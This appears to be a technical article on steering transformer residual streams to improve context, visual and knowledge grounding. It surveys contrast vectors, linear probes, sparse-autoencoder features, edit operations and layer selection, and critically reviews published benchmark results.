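# Editing transformer residual streams to strengthen grounding: methods, evidence and risks

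## The residual stream and three meanings of grounding

A large language model can base an answer on a document in the prompt, an image, or facts stored in its weights during training. An answer based on one of these sources is grounded in it. Models often give answers based on none of them, or on a different source from the one the user intended. One way to correct this is to leave the weights unchanged and, while the model runs, edit a set of its internal vectors called the residual stream.

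### How a transformer carries its working state

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Each vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each containing an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention block has several heads that work in parallel, and each head moves information from the vectors at earlier positions to the vector at the current position. The MLP is a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector at the current position into a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses these scores to pick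 the next token.

Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each one computes something from it and adds the result. Anand, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *ContextFocus*, write the update for token position $i$ at layer $l$ in two steps:

$$x_{M,i}^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \sum_{h} \mathrm{Attn}_h\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big)$$

$$x_i^{(l+1)} = x_{M,i}^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}\big(x_{M,i}^{(l)}\big)$$

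Here $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector on entry to the layer, the sum runs over the attention heads $h$, and the subscript $M$ marks the halfway point between the two blocks. The running vector $x_i$ is the residual stream at that position. (Real models also rescale the vector before a block reads it, a step called layer normalization, which these equations leave out.)

Applying the update again and again gives a plain sum. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, write the final vector as the token's starting vector plus one contribution $\Delta^{(l)}$ from each layer:

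$$x^{(L)} = x_{\text{embed}} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \Delta^{(l)}$$

This is why the stream can be read midway through the model. The partial sum after layer 20 has as many entries as the final vector, so one can apply the unembedding to it and see which tokens already score highest. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) did this in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* with GPT-2 XL, an older open model, on the prompt "Elon Musk was born in". The token "Cape", probably the start of "Cape Town", entered the top ten at layer 39, and "South" ranked first three layers later. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that this method mostly yields gibberish in early layers.

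The sum also explains why an edit in the middle can reach the output. Suppose someone adds a vector $v$, multiplied by a number $m$, to the stream on entry to layer $l$. Later blocks add to the stream and do not overwrite it, so $m v$ stays in the total, and the final vector becomes

$$\tilde{x}^{(L)} = x^{(L)} + m v + \sum_{k \ge l} \big(\tilde{\Delta}^{(k)} - \Delta^{(k)}\big)$$

where the last term collects everything that later blocks, at this position, compute differently because their input has changed. The person making the edit chooses $m v$. The last term depends on the weights and on the prompt, and only a run of the model reveals it.

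Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe two complications in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Information persists in the stream unless a later layer deletes it, and they saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons delete information by writing out the negative of what they read. They also estimate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the MLP neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about a hundred to one. An added vector may therefore overlap with something unrelated.

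### Concepts as directions

The individual entries of the vector mean little, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weight matrices to match, and get the same behaviour from the model. So researchers look for directions, where a direction is a vector $v$ such that moving the stream along $v$ corresponds to more or less of some concept. The claim that such directions exist is called the linear representation hypothesis, and it is still unproven.

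*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, that a network represents every concept it uses as a direction, from a weak form, that it represents at least some concepts this way. The strong form has counterexamples, such as days of the week, which lie on a circle in the activations of GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. The weak form is harder to refute, because finding one concept that isn't a direction doesn't disprove it. To address this, the survey treats a claim of linear representation as well defined only if it specifies the model, the location in the model, the definition of the concept and the dataset.

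How well a linear classifier can detect a feature can depend heavily on how the feature is defined. In a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, a linear classifier reached only 62–75% accuracy at telling black pieces from white ones, but 99% at telling "my" pieces from "your" pieces. The survey also reports that, for stored facts, researchers found linear representations of relations whose two halves often occur together in text, such as country and capital, but found none for rarer pairings such as company and chief executive.

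Editing the stream requires only the weak form, and only for the concept at issue, but a readable direction is not enough. Lee and colleagues stress that the best-known theoretical results cover only the last layer, whereas Anand and colleagues got their strongest effects at intermediate layers (layer 13 in Llama-3.1-8B). And a concept can be easy to read from the stream but have little effect on the output. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, looked for a direction that distinguishes a claim stated with authority from the same claim passed on as rumour. A direction learned on questions about countries separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly on questions about states, and vice versa. Yet no single-layer edit along it had an effect above 0.038, while the wording itself shifted the model's choices by 0.45 to 0.49. Editing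 eight layers at once, on the same task used to learn the direction, had a much larger effect.

Even a usable direction is an approximation. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists the usual problems: directions vary between layers or languages, and directions for different concepts are rarely exactly orthogonal, so changing one tends to change others.

### From description to steering

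Elhage and colleagues developed the residual-stream account in 2021 to reverse-engineer very small models, mostly transformers with at most two layers and no MLP blocks. In 2023, three methods applied the account to editing a model's activations. Activation addition, as Anand and colleagues describe it, runs the model on two prompts with opposite meanings, such as "happy" and "sad", subtracts one set of activations from the other, and adds the difference during a later run. Inference-time intervention aimed specifically at truthful answers. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues presented contrastive activation addition in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2024, first version 2023). This method averages the difference in activations over many pairs of positive and negative examples of a behaviour, such as factual and hallucinatory responses, and adds the average at every token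 position after the user's prompt.

All three are forms of steering, which changes activations during a run but not the weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training. For example, *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) trained models to prefer responses that follow a supplied passage over ones that contradict it. Prompting changes only the input text. Weight editing changes a small, chosen part of the weights to replace one stored fact, such as Musk's birthplace, while leaving other facts alone.

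### Which source?

The word "grounding" covers three properties, and an edit that strengthens one can weaken another.

An answer has context grounding when text in the prompt supports it. If the prompt includes a recent article that names Brian Niccol as the head of Starbucks, the grounded answer to "Who runs Starbucks?" is "Brian Niccol", even if the model's training data ended under his predecessor. An answer has visual grounding when an image supports it. If the image shows a blue strawberry, the grounded answer to "What colour is this strawberry?" is "blue". Knowledge grounding means that the model's answers match what it has reliably stored in its weights, called parametric knowledge, and that it does not make up facts it lacks. For example, it answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France without a document, but does not guess the birthday of a private person it has no record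 of.

If a document in the prompt gives the capital of France as Lyon, the context-grounded answer is "Lyon" and the knowledge-grounded answer is "Paris", so no one-city answer can satisfy both. The sources also conflict in the Starbucks case, but there the document is right and the model's memory is out of date. An instruction to "amplify grounding" therefore doesn't specify which edit to make unless it also specifies which source the model should rely on.

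Published experiments show the conflict. In one example from Anand and colleagues, a passage gives Irish as the official language of France. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B contradicts the passage and answers that the language is French. With their context-grounding vector added, it answers Irish, which counts as a success on the measure they were trying to improve. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) uses an altered image and two questions, "What color is this strawberry?" and "What color are most strawberries?", to derive two steering vectors, one toward the image and one toward stored knowledge.

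The three abilities also come apart across whole models. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, scored 15 models on separate sets of questions. OpenAI's o3 got 36.2% on staying within a supplied document and 57.1% on answering from memory. Claude 4.5 Opus got 62.1% and 30.6%. On questions about images the two were nearly level, at 39.9% and 39.2%. The question sets differ in difficulty, so comparing o3's two scores with each other proves little, but the reversal between the models is hard to explain if grounding is one ability. (The image questions also call for some world knowledge, so they are an impure measure of visual grounding.)

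### The knowledge-conflict test

Most work on context grounding measures it by making the prompt contradict what the model has memorized. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) introduced the usual method. Researchers take a question whose answer the model should have stored and a passage that contains that answer, then replace the answer in the passage with a different one. They then ask the model the question and see which of the two answers it gives.

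Bi and colleagues' benchmark, ConFiQA, uses this method on a larger scale. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and used only popular entities so that models would probably have memorized the facts. ChatGPT-4 wrote a passage around each fact, and the researchers then replaced the answer and its aliases with another entity of the same type. Some questions take several steps. In one, the passages describe the English footballer Bobby Moore as American and Željko Komšić as president of the United States, and the question is who is head of state of Moore's country of citizenship. The context answer is Komšić, and the memory answer is Charles III.

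Two numbers summarize the results. The context-answer rate, $p_c$, is the share of outputs that contain the prompt's answer. The memory-answer rate, $p_o$, is the share that contain the stored one. Bi and colleagues count an output toward $p_c$ only if it neither negates the prompt's answer nor mentions the original. Many papers add the memorization ratio:

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_c}$$

The ratio is convenient but can mislead, because it leaves out every output that contains neither answer. When Bi and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B a prompt designed to make it follow the passage, the ratio on single-step questions improved from 55.3% to 48.2%, even though the context-answer rate fell from 35.8% to 32.7%. The model had become less likely to give either answer. Readers need the rate of each answer to judge a claim of improved grounding.

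The test also assumes that the model has stored the original answer. If it hasn't, there is no conflict to measure, and *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) notes that the memorization ratio cannot distinguish between models' behaviour on such questions. Researchers can check for this by first asking each question without the passage, as Shih and colleagues did for their questions about countries and states.

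The test's format leaves other gaps. It checks only for one short string, so an output passes even if it surrounds the right name with three invented sentences. It also has no category for a long summary whose claims the document only partly supports. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) addresses that case by evaluating long responses against a whole document, but steering papers that report only the two rates do not cover it.

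Hedged answers score worst. In another example from Anand and colleagues, the passage credits the score of the film *Titanic* to John Williams. The unsteered model replied that James Horner wrote it, and added that the context had named Williams. A reader of that reply learns what the passage claims and that the claim is false. Under the stricter matching rule, the reply counts only as a memory answer, while the steered reply, which credits Williams without comment, counts as grounded.

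## Finding a direction that tracks grounding

The vector added to the residual stream to strengthen grounding can come from averaging over contrast pairs, training a linear probe, or choosing features from a sparse autoencoder. All three methods start from two sets of examples, one in which the model relies on a source and one in which it doesn't. The vector captures whatever differs between the two sets, which may be grounding or something correlated with it.

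### Difference in means

A contrast pair consists of two inputs that should differ only in the property of interest. Write $h(p)$ for the residual-stream vector at the last token of prompt $p$, at some chosen layer. Given $n$ pairs, each with a positive prompt $p_i^+$ and a negative prompt $p_i^-$, the difference in means is

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h(p_i^+) - h(p_i^-)\big)$$

The researcher writes the prompt pairs, runs the model once on each prompt, saves the vectors, subtracts one from the other within each pair, and averages the differences. This requires no training, and the only label needed is which prompt in each pair is which. Averaging tends to cancel anything peculiar to one pair, such as its topic, but it keeps any difference common to all the pairs, including those the researcher didn't want.

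Anand and colleagues built their ContextFocus vector from 1,501 questions in NQ-Swap, a knowledge-conflict dataset. In one passage, Mirai Nagasu replaces Rob Reiner as the actor who played Mike Stivic in the sitcom *All in the Family*. The positive prompt contains an instruction to answer from the passage, followed by the passage and the question. The negative prompt contains only the question. The researchers drew each instruction at random from 20 wordings so that averaging would remove the effect of any particular wording.

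Averaging removes the differences in wording, but the positive prompts are also longer than the negative ones, and they all contain a document and an instruction to use it. These differences remain in the average.

### What the contrast contains

Anand and colleagues took the contrast apart to see which differences matter. With $s$ for the instruction, $c$ for the passage and $q$ for the question, they compared three vectors, each averaged over examples:

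$$v_{\text{ctx}} = h(c,q) - h(q)$$

$$v_{\text{sys}} = h(s,c,q) - h(c,q)$$

$$v_{\text{comb}} = h(s,c,q) - h(q)$$

On NQ-Swap, unsteered Llama-3.1-8B gave the passage's answer 55.5% of the time and the memory answer 22.8% of the time. The context-only vector $v_{\text{ctx}}$ changed these rates to 67.0% and 11.4%, the instruction-only vector $v_{\text{sys}}$ to 64.0% and 18.1%, and the combined vector to 75.4% and 8.0%. Anand and colleagues conclude that contrasting the passage and the instruction jointly best captures context-faithful behaviour.

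A simpler explanation is that the combined vector works better because it is longer. Adding the first two formulas cancels the $h(c,q)$ terms, so $v_{\text{comb}}$ equals $v_{\text{ctx}} + v_{\text{sys}}$. The gains nearly add up too, with 11.5 and 8.5 points for the separate vectors and 19.9 for the combined one. Unless two vectors point against each other, their sum is longer than either, and at the same multiplier a longer vector makes a larger edit. The ablation therefore shows that both differences help, but not whether the combined vector points in a better direction or just makes a larger edit. Comparing all three vectors at equal length would settle that.

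The same researchers also tried a more tightly matched contrast, in the style of contrastive activation addition. Both prompts contain the same passage, the same question and the same two options, one beginning "According to the context" and the other "Notwithstanding the context". Prompt length, instruction wording and the presence of a document are therefore held constant, and the prompts differ only in the last character, an A or a B that commits the model to one option. The context option is A in half the pairs and B in the other half, so the effect of the letter itself averages out. The resulting vector scored 69.5%, against 75.4% for the looser contrast. Perhaps some of the unwanted differences in the looser contrast help on this test, which always counts following the document as correct. A higher score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a vector isolates grounding.

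Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, tested more directly whether the contrast needs a conflict. Their basic pair is a question alone and the same question after a passage that asserts a false answer. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly without the passage, both as written and in four paraphrases, but answered with the false answer when given the passage. They subtracted in the opposite order to Anand and colleagues, so adding their vector favours memory and subtracting it favours the passage.

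They then built two comparison vectors the same way, replacing the conflicting passage with one that agrees with the stored answer (aligned) or one unrelated to the question (irrelevant). The table gives the percentage of outputs with the desired answer on four datasets. ParaConflict, MacNoise and CounterFact contain false factual claims. MemoTrap contains instructions to end a familiar phrase in an unfamiliar way, so "context" there means the instruction.

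| Dataset | Steered toward | Unsteered | Conflicting passage | Aligned passage | Irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | Memory | 15.9 | 86.5 | 72.6 | 74.0 |
| MacNoise | Memory | 46.2 | 73.5 | 67.1 | 62.1 |
| MemoTrap | Memory | 67.1 | 84.1 | 71.7 | 75.3 |
| CounterFact | Memory | 36.0 | 54.4 | 46.1 | 49.1 |
| ParaConflict | Context | 81.7 | 96.5 | 84.4 | 83.2 |
| MacNoise | Context | 27.4 | 44.5 | 31.2 | 34.0 |
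| MemoTrap | Context | 29.7 | 57.0 | 49.9 | 47.5 |
| CounterFact | Context | 60.8 | 64.1 | 57.6 | 55.1 |

Lou and colleagues stress that the conflicting contrast performs best in every row, which they take as evidence that the direction tracks the choice between sources and not just sensitivity to context. But when they steered toward memory on ParaConflict, the two contrasts without a conflict produced about 80% of the gain. Much of that effect seems to come simply from the presence of a passage. Removing the signal that a passage is present leaves the stream closer to its state after a bare question, which the model answers from memory.

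Contrast pairs without a real conflict seem to help less when steering toward context than toward memory, probably because the prompt already contains a passage and adding more of the same signal changes little. On ParaConflict, the aligned and irrelevant contrasts gained only 2.7 and 1.5 points, against 14.8 for the conflicting one. On CounterFact, they made the model less likely to follow the context than with no steering, although on MemoTrap they produced roughly two thirds to three quarters of the conflicting contrast's gain. Pairs meant to strengthen context grounding should therefore contain real conflicts, while steering toward memory can achieve much of its effect without them.

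The three vectors are also similar to one another. Lou and colleagues found cosine similarities from 0.875 to 0.899, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. Even at a cosine of 0.9, each vector has a component perpendicular to the other that is about 44% of its length, so the vectors could still have quite different effects. Some of the similarity arises because all three differences start from the same bare-question average.

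### Which text and which token

Every formula above uses the stream at the last token of the prompt, before the model answers. One could instead read it during the answer, or average over many tokens. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, varied this choice while keeping the same kind of edit. They tried to make three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters mention a given concept, adopt a style, refuse, or produce readable nonsense, but they did not test grounding.

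The best source on average was the last token of a prompt that asks for the behaviour but contains no answer, with a success rate of 0.476. Averaging over the tokens of an answer that displays the behaviour, without the prompt, gave 0.198, the lowest of the six combinations tested. Averaging over both prompt and answer gave 0.426.

Their explanation is that a state just before an answer encodes what the model is about to do, while a state after it mostly records what the text already contains. They tested this on tasks such as giving a word's antonym. Vectors from prompts that stopped just before the answer "small" made the model produce antonyms far more reliably than vectors from text that included it. They also extracted a direction from the pre-answer states and removed it from the vectors taken from text that included the answer. Success fell by 8 to 22 percentage points, so those vectors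 had worked partly because they contained the same direction.

Pre-answer states also contain much that is unrelated to the behaviour, such as the chat format and the user's question. To remove it, Ye and colleagues pair each prompt with a copy that keeps the final question and the opening words of the reply but drops the instruction and examples that call for the behaviour. They then subtract one state from the other, which they call tail subtraction. Compared with using ordinary negative examples, this raised the success of mean-based vectors from 0.601 to 0.863 in Gemma-2-9B, from 0.348 to 0.546 in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 0.584 to 0.725 in Qwen2.5-7B. These figures are the best over a grid of layers and strengths, so they are better for comparing sources than for predicting how well one preset edit would work.

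If the finding carries over to grounding, the prompt pairs used by Anand and colleagues and by Lou and colleagues are already close to good practice, since in both cases the subtracted prompt ends in the same question. The finding might also partly explain the multiple-choice vector's weaker result, because that vector comes from a token at which the choice has already been made.

### Linear probes

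A linear probe is a classifier that reads a property from the stream. It needs examples with labels, say $y=1$ for a statement that the source does not support and $y=0$ for one that it does, but they don't have to come in pairs. The usual form is logistic regression,

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top h + b)}}$$

where $h$ is the activation at a chosen layer and token, and training picks the weights $w$ and the bias $b$ that make the estimated probability $\hat{y}$ fit the labels. The vector $w$ is then the candidate direction.

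A probe and a difference in means can point in quite different directions even when they come from the same data. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the average activations of the two classes. If both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best linear classifier has

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ shrinks directions in which activations vary a lot for unrelated reasons and magnifies directions in which they vary little. This helps classification but can hurt steering, because a low-variance direction that separates the classes well may have little influence on later layers.

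Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, steered models on knowledge conflicts with both a probe direction and a difference-in-means vector. The probe's success depended heavily on the model. In Gemma-2-2B, it raised the success rate from 41.1% to only 42.4%, while the difference in means raised it to 60.3%. In Llama-2-7B, the probe raised the rate from 38.1% to 65.4%, slightly above the 63.6% achieved with the difference in means.

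*A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025), a workshop poster at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes the most detailed probe for context grounding. A frozen "observer" model, which need not be the model that wrote the text, reads a source followed by a candidate sentence. The probe then uses the observer's residual stream at the closing full stop to estimate whether the source supports the sentence. The main observers were Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

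A GPT-4.1 model wrote supported and unsupported summary sentences for training and testing, based on articles from two news datasets, CNN/DailyMail and XSum. The researchers also released ContraTales, 2,000 very short stories whose last sentence either fits or contradicts a fact stated at the start. In one, Jack has been bald for ten years, and at the end of the day he goes to the barber shop for either scalp oil or a haircut. The contradictory ending introduces no new names or topics, so counting unfamiliar words helps little in detecting it.

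O'Neill and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and equal 1 for a perfect classifier. The probe scored 0.99 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.97 on XSum, 5 to 8 points above the best alternative, which measures how much of a model's attention goes to the source. On ContraTales, the probe scored 0.75, which is 9 to 27 points above the alternatives. The paper's headline range of 5 to 27 points combines these two comparisons. In a separate sweep over layers, the 27-billion-parameter observer reached 0.84 on ContraTales.

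A probe can learn any cue that predicts the label. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that in the news data, this cue could be a stylistic trace of the instruction to invent a detail. The probe lost little accuracy when they trained it on one news dataset and tested it on the other, while a classifier based on word overlap fell from 0.78 to 0.42. But the same generation procedure produced both datasets, so any trace it left would be in both. The probe's lower score on ContraTales is probably a better measure of how well it detects contradiction.

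O'Neill and colleagues found a more specific confound by running the probe on a million stretches of ordinary text. The passages with the lowest scores, which should be the best grounded, were consistently repetitive, and many contained the same sentence twice. This makes some sense, because the earlier text supports a sentence that repeats it. But editing along this direction could encourage repetition.

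A steering experiment by O'Neill and colleagues suggests that moving activations along a probe's direction affects hallucination. They trained the probe on layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, scaled its direction to length 1, multiplied it by numbers from −60 to +60, and added it once at the start of each of 128 news summaries. At +60, a GPT-4.1 judge found unsupported content in 86% of summaries, and fewer than 5% were repetitive. At −60, the setting meant to improve grounding, 35% had unsupported content and 84% were repetitive. They plot the unsteered rates but do not state them, so the size of the improvement is unclear. They interpret the result as causal control over hallucination. The edit does change the output, but a repetitive summary has little room for unsupported claims, so the lower rate may come more from repetition than from better use of the article.

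### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies a large set of candidate directions before anyone mentions grounding. It encodes an activation $x$ as a much longer list of feature activations $a$, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds $x$ from the list:

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. Column $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction $f_j$ of feature $j$ in the residual stream, and $a_j$ is how strongly that feature is active. In the standard version, training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the $a_j$. Training requires a very large number of residual-stream activations but no labels. Researchers have published trained SAEs for some open models, including Gemma-2.

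Labelled examples come in at the next step. The researcher runs the positive and negative examples through the SAE, scores every feature, keeps the $k$ highest, and adds them up:

$$v = \sum_{j \in F^+} \bar{a}_j^{+} f_j - \sum_{j \in F^-} \bar{a}_j^{-} f_j$$

where $F^+$ and $F^-$ hold the selected features that are more active on the positive and on the negative examples, and $\bar{a}_j^{+}$ and $\bar{a}_j^{-}$ are their average activations there. Liu and colleagues compare four ways of scoring. One uses the difference in average activation, another the difference in how often the feature is active, and a third requires a feature to rank high on both. The fourth, from a method for knowledge conflicts called SpARE, uses mutual information, meaning how much a feature's activation reveals about how the model behaves. If one side of the contrast always has a document, a feature for "this prompt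 contains a document" can score high on any of the first three measures. An SAE makes such a feature easier to notice, because one can look at the texts that activate it, but the scores don't remove it.

On knowledge conflicts in Llama-2-7B, all four selections beat the ordinary difference in means, with success rates of 68.5% to 70.0% against 63.6%. In Gemma-2-2B, all four did worse than the difference in means, with 58.5% to 59.8% against 60.3%.

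The ranking is also only a rough guide. When Liu and colleagues raised $k$ from 100 to 1,500, success levelled off or fell. When they kept the top 50 features and drew another 50 at random from ranks 50 to 150, some of these mixtures beat the top 100. They attributed part of the problem to feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several similar features, some scoring high and others low. To address this, they added features that point in nearly the same direction as the top-ranked ones, which raised success on knowledge conflicts by 0.1 to 1.8 points.

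Another reason for poor rankings is that a feature can respond to something in the input without having much influence on the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure the two separately. For each feature, they use the unembedding to list the 20 tokens its direction favours most. The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature which also appear on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and calculate

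$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{edited}} - P_{\text{original}}, \qquad P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p$$

where $p$ and $r$ are the probability and rank of the highest-ranked token on the list and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary.

Few features in Gemma-2 had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores, and those in the last third mostly had high output scores. A layer-8 feature that responds to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Amplifying it a little had no effect, and amplifying it a lot made the model output "school school school". A layer-22 feature for hair had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it by the right amount produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

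Arad and colleagues report that discarding features with low output scores makes SAE steering two to three times better. In their own data on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, filtering raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, but only from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. The improvement reaches about threefold only against the lower SAE scores published by the benchmark's creators, 0.191 and 0.140. Plain prompting scored above 1.07 in both comparisons.

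The output score suits a concept like hair, which has its own vocabulary, but context grounding has no such vocabulary. The right answer is "Brian Niccol" for one document and "Irish" for another, so a feature that makes the model use the document need not favour any fixed list of tokens. Filtering by output score could therefore discard that feature.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied such features in Gemma-2-2B in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They looked for features that are active when the model copies a word from earlier in the prompt or applies a rule the prompt has just introduced. They then removed one feature at a time in many prompts and recorded how each output token's score changed. For these features, the changes were mostly diffuse, with no shared pattern across prompts. Features tied to stored facts, such as which country a city is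 in, had more orderly effects, but these also usually spanned several directions. Few of the features they tested had effects along a single direction.

Hoang and colleagues take this as a warning that a feature can be interpretable and affect the output without offering a stable direction for steering. For grounding, however, scattered token effects don't distinguish a useful feature from a useless one. A feature that helps the model copy from the passage should promote a different token in each prompt, because each passage contains a different answer. Measuring the context-answer rate across many passages with different answers would tell the two apart.

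## Making the edit: operation, layer, token and strength

Someone who has found a grounding direction still has to choose an operation, a layer, the tokens to edit and a strength. Published methods for context grounding differ on all of these, and the choices can matter as much as the direction itself. Anand and colleagues used one vector at one layer and got context-answer rates ranging from 24.3% to 70.8% by changing only the vector's multiplier.

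### Operations on the stream

Write $h$ for the stream vector at one layer and token, $v$ for the grounding direction, and $\hat v$ for the same direction scaled to length 1. The most common edit adds a multiple of the vector:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

This moves every $h$ by the same amount, whether or not the model was already going to follow the passage.

Researchers measure the strength $\alpha$ in different units, so a strength of 2 means little unless the unit is defined. Anand and colleagues multiply the raw difference in means, so a strength of 1 adds the average gap between their two kinds of prompt. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) steer a model's stated confidence. They first rescale the vector to the average length of the activations at that layer, so a strength of 0.5 adds a vector half that long. In *MicroLens*, a tool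 for reading and editing the stream, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) scale by the length of the vector they are editing, $h' = h + \alpha\lVert h\rVert\hat v$. Relative units make strengths easier to compare across layers, because stream vectors usually get longer with depth.

To delete a signal, one removes the component of $h$ along the direction:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v$$

The dot product $h\cdot\hat v$ measures how far $h$ extends along $\hat v$, and subtracting $(h\cdot\hat v)\hat v$ from $h$ brings that component to zero. This edit can be used to suppress reliance on memory or to test whether the model needs the signal. It has no strength to tune, but zero can be an unusual value, for example if the component averages 6 on ordinary prompts.

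One can instead set the component to a chosen value $c$:

$$h' = h + (c - h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v$$

A natural choice for $c$ is the average component on prompts where the model followed the passage. Each $h$ then moves only far enough to reach that value. Repeating the edit doesn't change the result, since setting the component to 5 twice leaves it at 5, whereas adding 5 twice adds 10. However, setting gives every prompt the same value along $\hat v$, which erases any useful differences between prompts in that direction.

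Zahedi and colleagues combine removal and addition in a swap, which replaces an old concept $o$ with a new one $n$:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat d_o)\,\hat d_o + s\,\lvert h\cdot\hat d_o\rvert\,\hat d_n$$

Here $\hat d_o$ and $\hat d_n$ are the directions of the two concepts and $s$ is the strength. An experiment on Gemma-3-4B swapped one country for another at the country's token, with $s=2$, in prompts that asked for the capital. At the best layer, the model gave the new country's capital for 73% of pairs, while random edits of the same size never produced it. The swaps moved the vector by only 1–5% of its length.

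To edit SAE features, one changes the activations of a chosen set $F$ from $a_j$ to $a'_j$ by adding the difference along their directions $f_j$:

$$h' = h + \sum_{j\in F}(a'_j - a_j)\,f_j$$

Setting $a'_j$ to zero switches a feature off, and setting it to the feature's average on grounded examples switches it on. It is safer to add this difference to $h$ than to replace $h$ with the SAE's edited reconstruction. An SAE never reconstructs $h$ exactly, so replacing $h$ would discard whatever the SAE failed to capture and could change the output even if no feature were edited.

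### Why a large edit weakens everything else

Layer normalization rescales the stream to a standard size before each block reads it. For example, the toy stream $h=(3,4,0)$ has length 5, and scaling it to length 1 gives $(0.60, 0.80, 0)$. Adding 5 along the third axis produces $(3,4,5)$, which has length $\sqrt{50}\approx 7.07$ and becomes $(0.42, 0.57, 0.71)$ when scaled to length 1. The next block therefore receives the first two entries 29% smaller, even though the edit didn't change them directly.

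If an edit is perpendicular to $h$ and $r$ times as long, everything already in $h$ shrinks by the factor

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}$$

The loss is 3% at $r=0.25$, 29% at $r=1$ and 55% at $r=2$. For a grounding edit, the part that shrinks includes information the model has gathered from the document, so a strong push toward using the document can weaken the information about its contents that reaches later layers.

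Shrinking the edited vector back to its old length doesn't undo this, because $(3,4,5)$ becomes $(2.12, 2.83, 3.54)$, which normalizes to the same values. Shrinking does keep the longer stream from outweighing what later blocks add. Removing a component has the opposite effect. Zeroing the first entry of $(3,4,0)$ gives $(0,4,0)$, and the normalized second entry rises from 0.80 to 1.00.

The same dilution happens in real models, whose vectors have thousands of entries, although these models also multiply each entry by a learned number and some subtract the mean first.

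### Choosing a layer

Anand and colleagues chose the layer by testing each layer's vector in turn on 200 held-out NQ-Swap questions, with a multiplier of 2, and keeping the layer with the highest context-answer rate. This was layer 13 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 11 in Mistral-7B and layer 32 in Llama-3.1-70B.

Lou and colleagues chose without looking at any steered answers. At each layer they averaged the last-token activations over bare questions (clean) and over the same questions with a contradicting passage (conflict), and picked the layer where the two averages had the lowest cosine similarity:

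$$\ell = \arg\min_i \; \cos\!\big(\bar h^{(i)}_{\text{clean}},\, \bar h^{(i)}_{\text{conflict}}\big)$$

They excluded the final layer when its low similarity reflected an answer that was already determined. The rule selected layer 10 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 in both Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and layer 21 in Qwen3-8B.

The sweep measures the outcome of interest directly, but it is slower and noisier. It takes 6,400 generated answers for a 32-layer model, whereas one pass per prompt supplies the activations for every layer. With 200 questions, a rate near 70% has a standard error of about 3 points, so the best-scoring layer may be ahead of its neighbours by chance. The sweep also uses a multiplier of 2 at every layer, although the same multiplier can have a small effect at one layer and a large effect at another, so a layer could score worse because 2 was the wrong strength for it.

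The cosine rule avoids these problems but relies on a proxy. A low cosine shows that the passage changed the model's state a lot, but the change may not concern the choice between sources. Lou and colleagues checked the proxy by steering at each layer separately, and they report that the most effective layers generally matched the low-cosine ones in all four models. The rule is therefore a reasonable way to shortlist layers, though I would still want a small sweep around the layers it selects.

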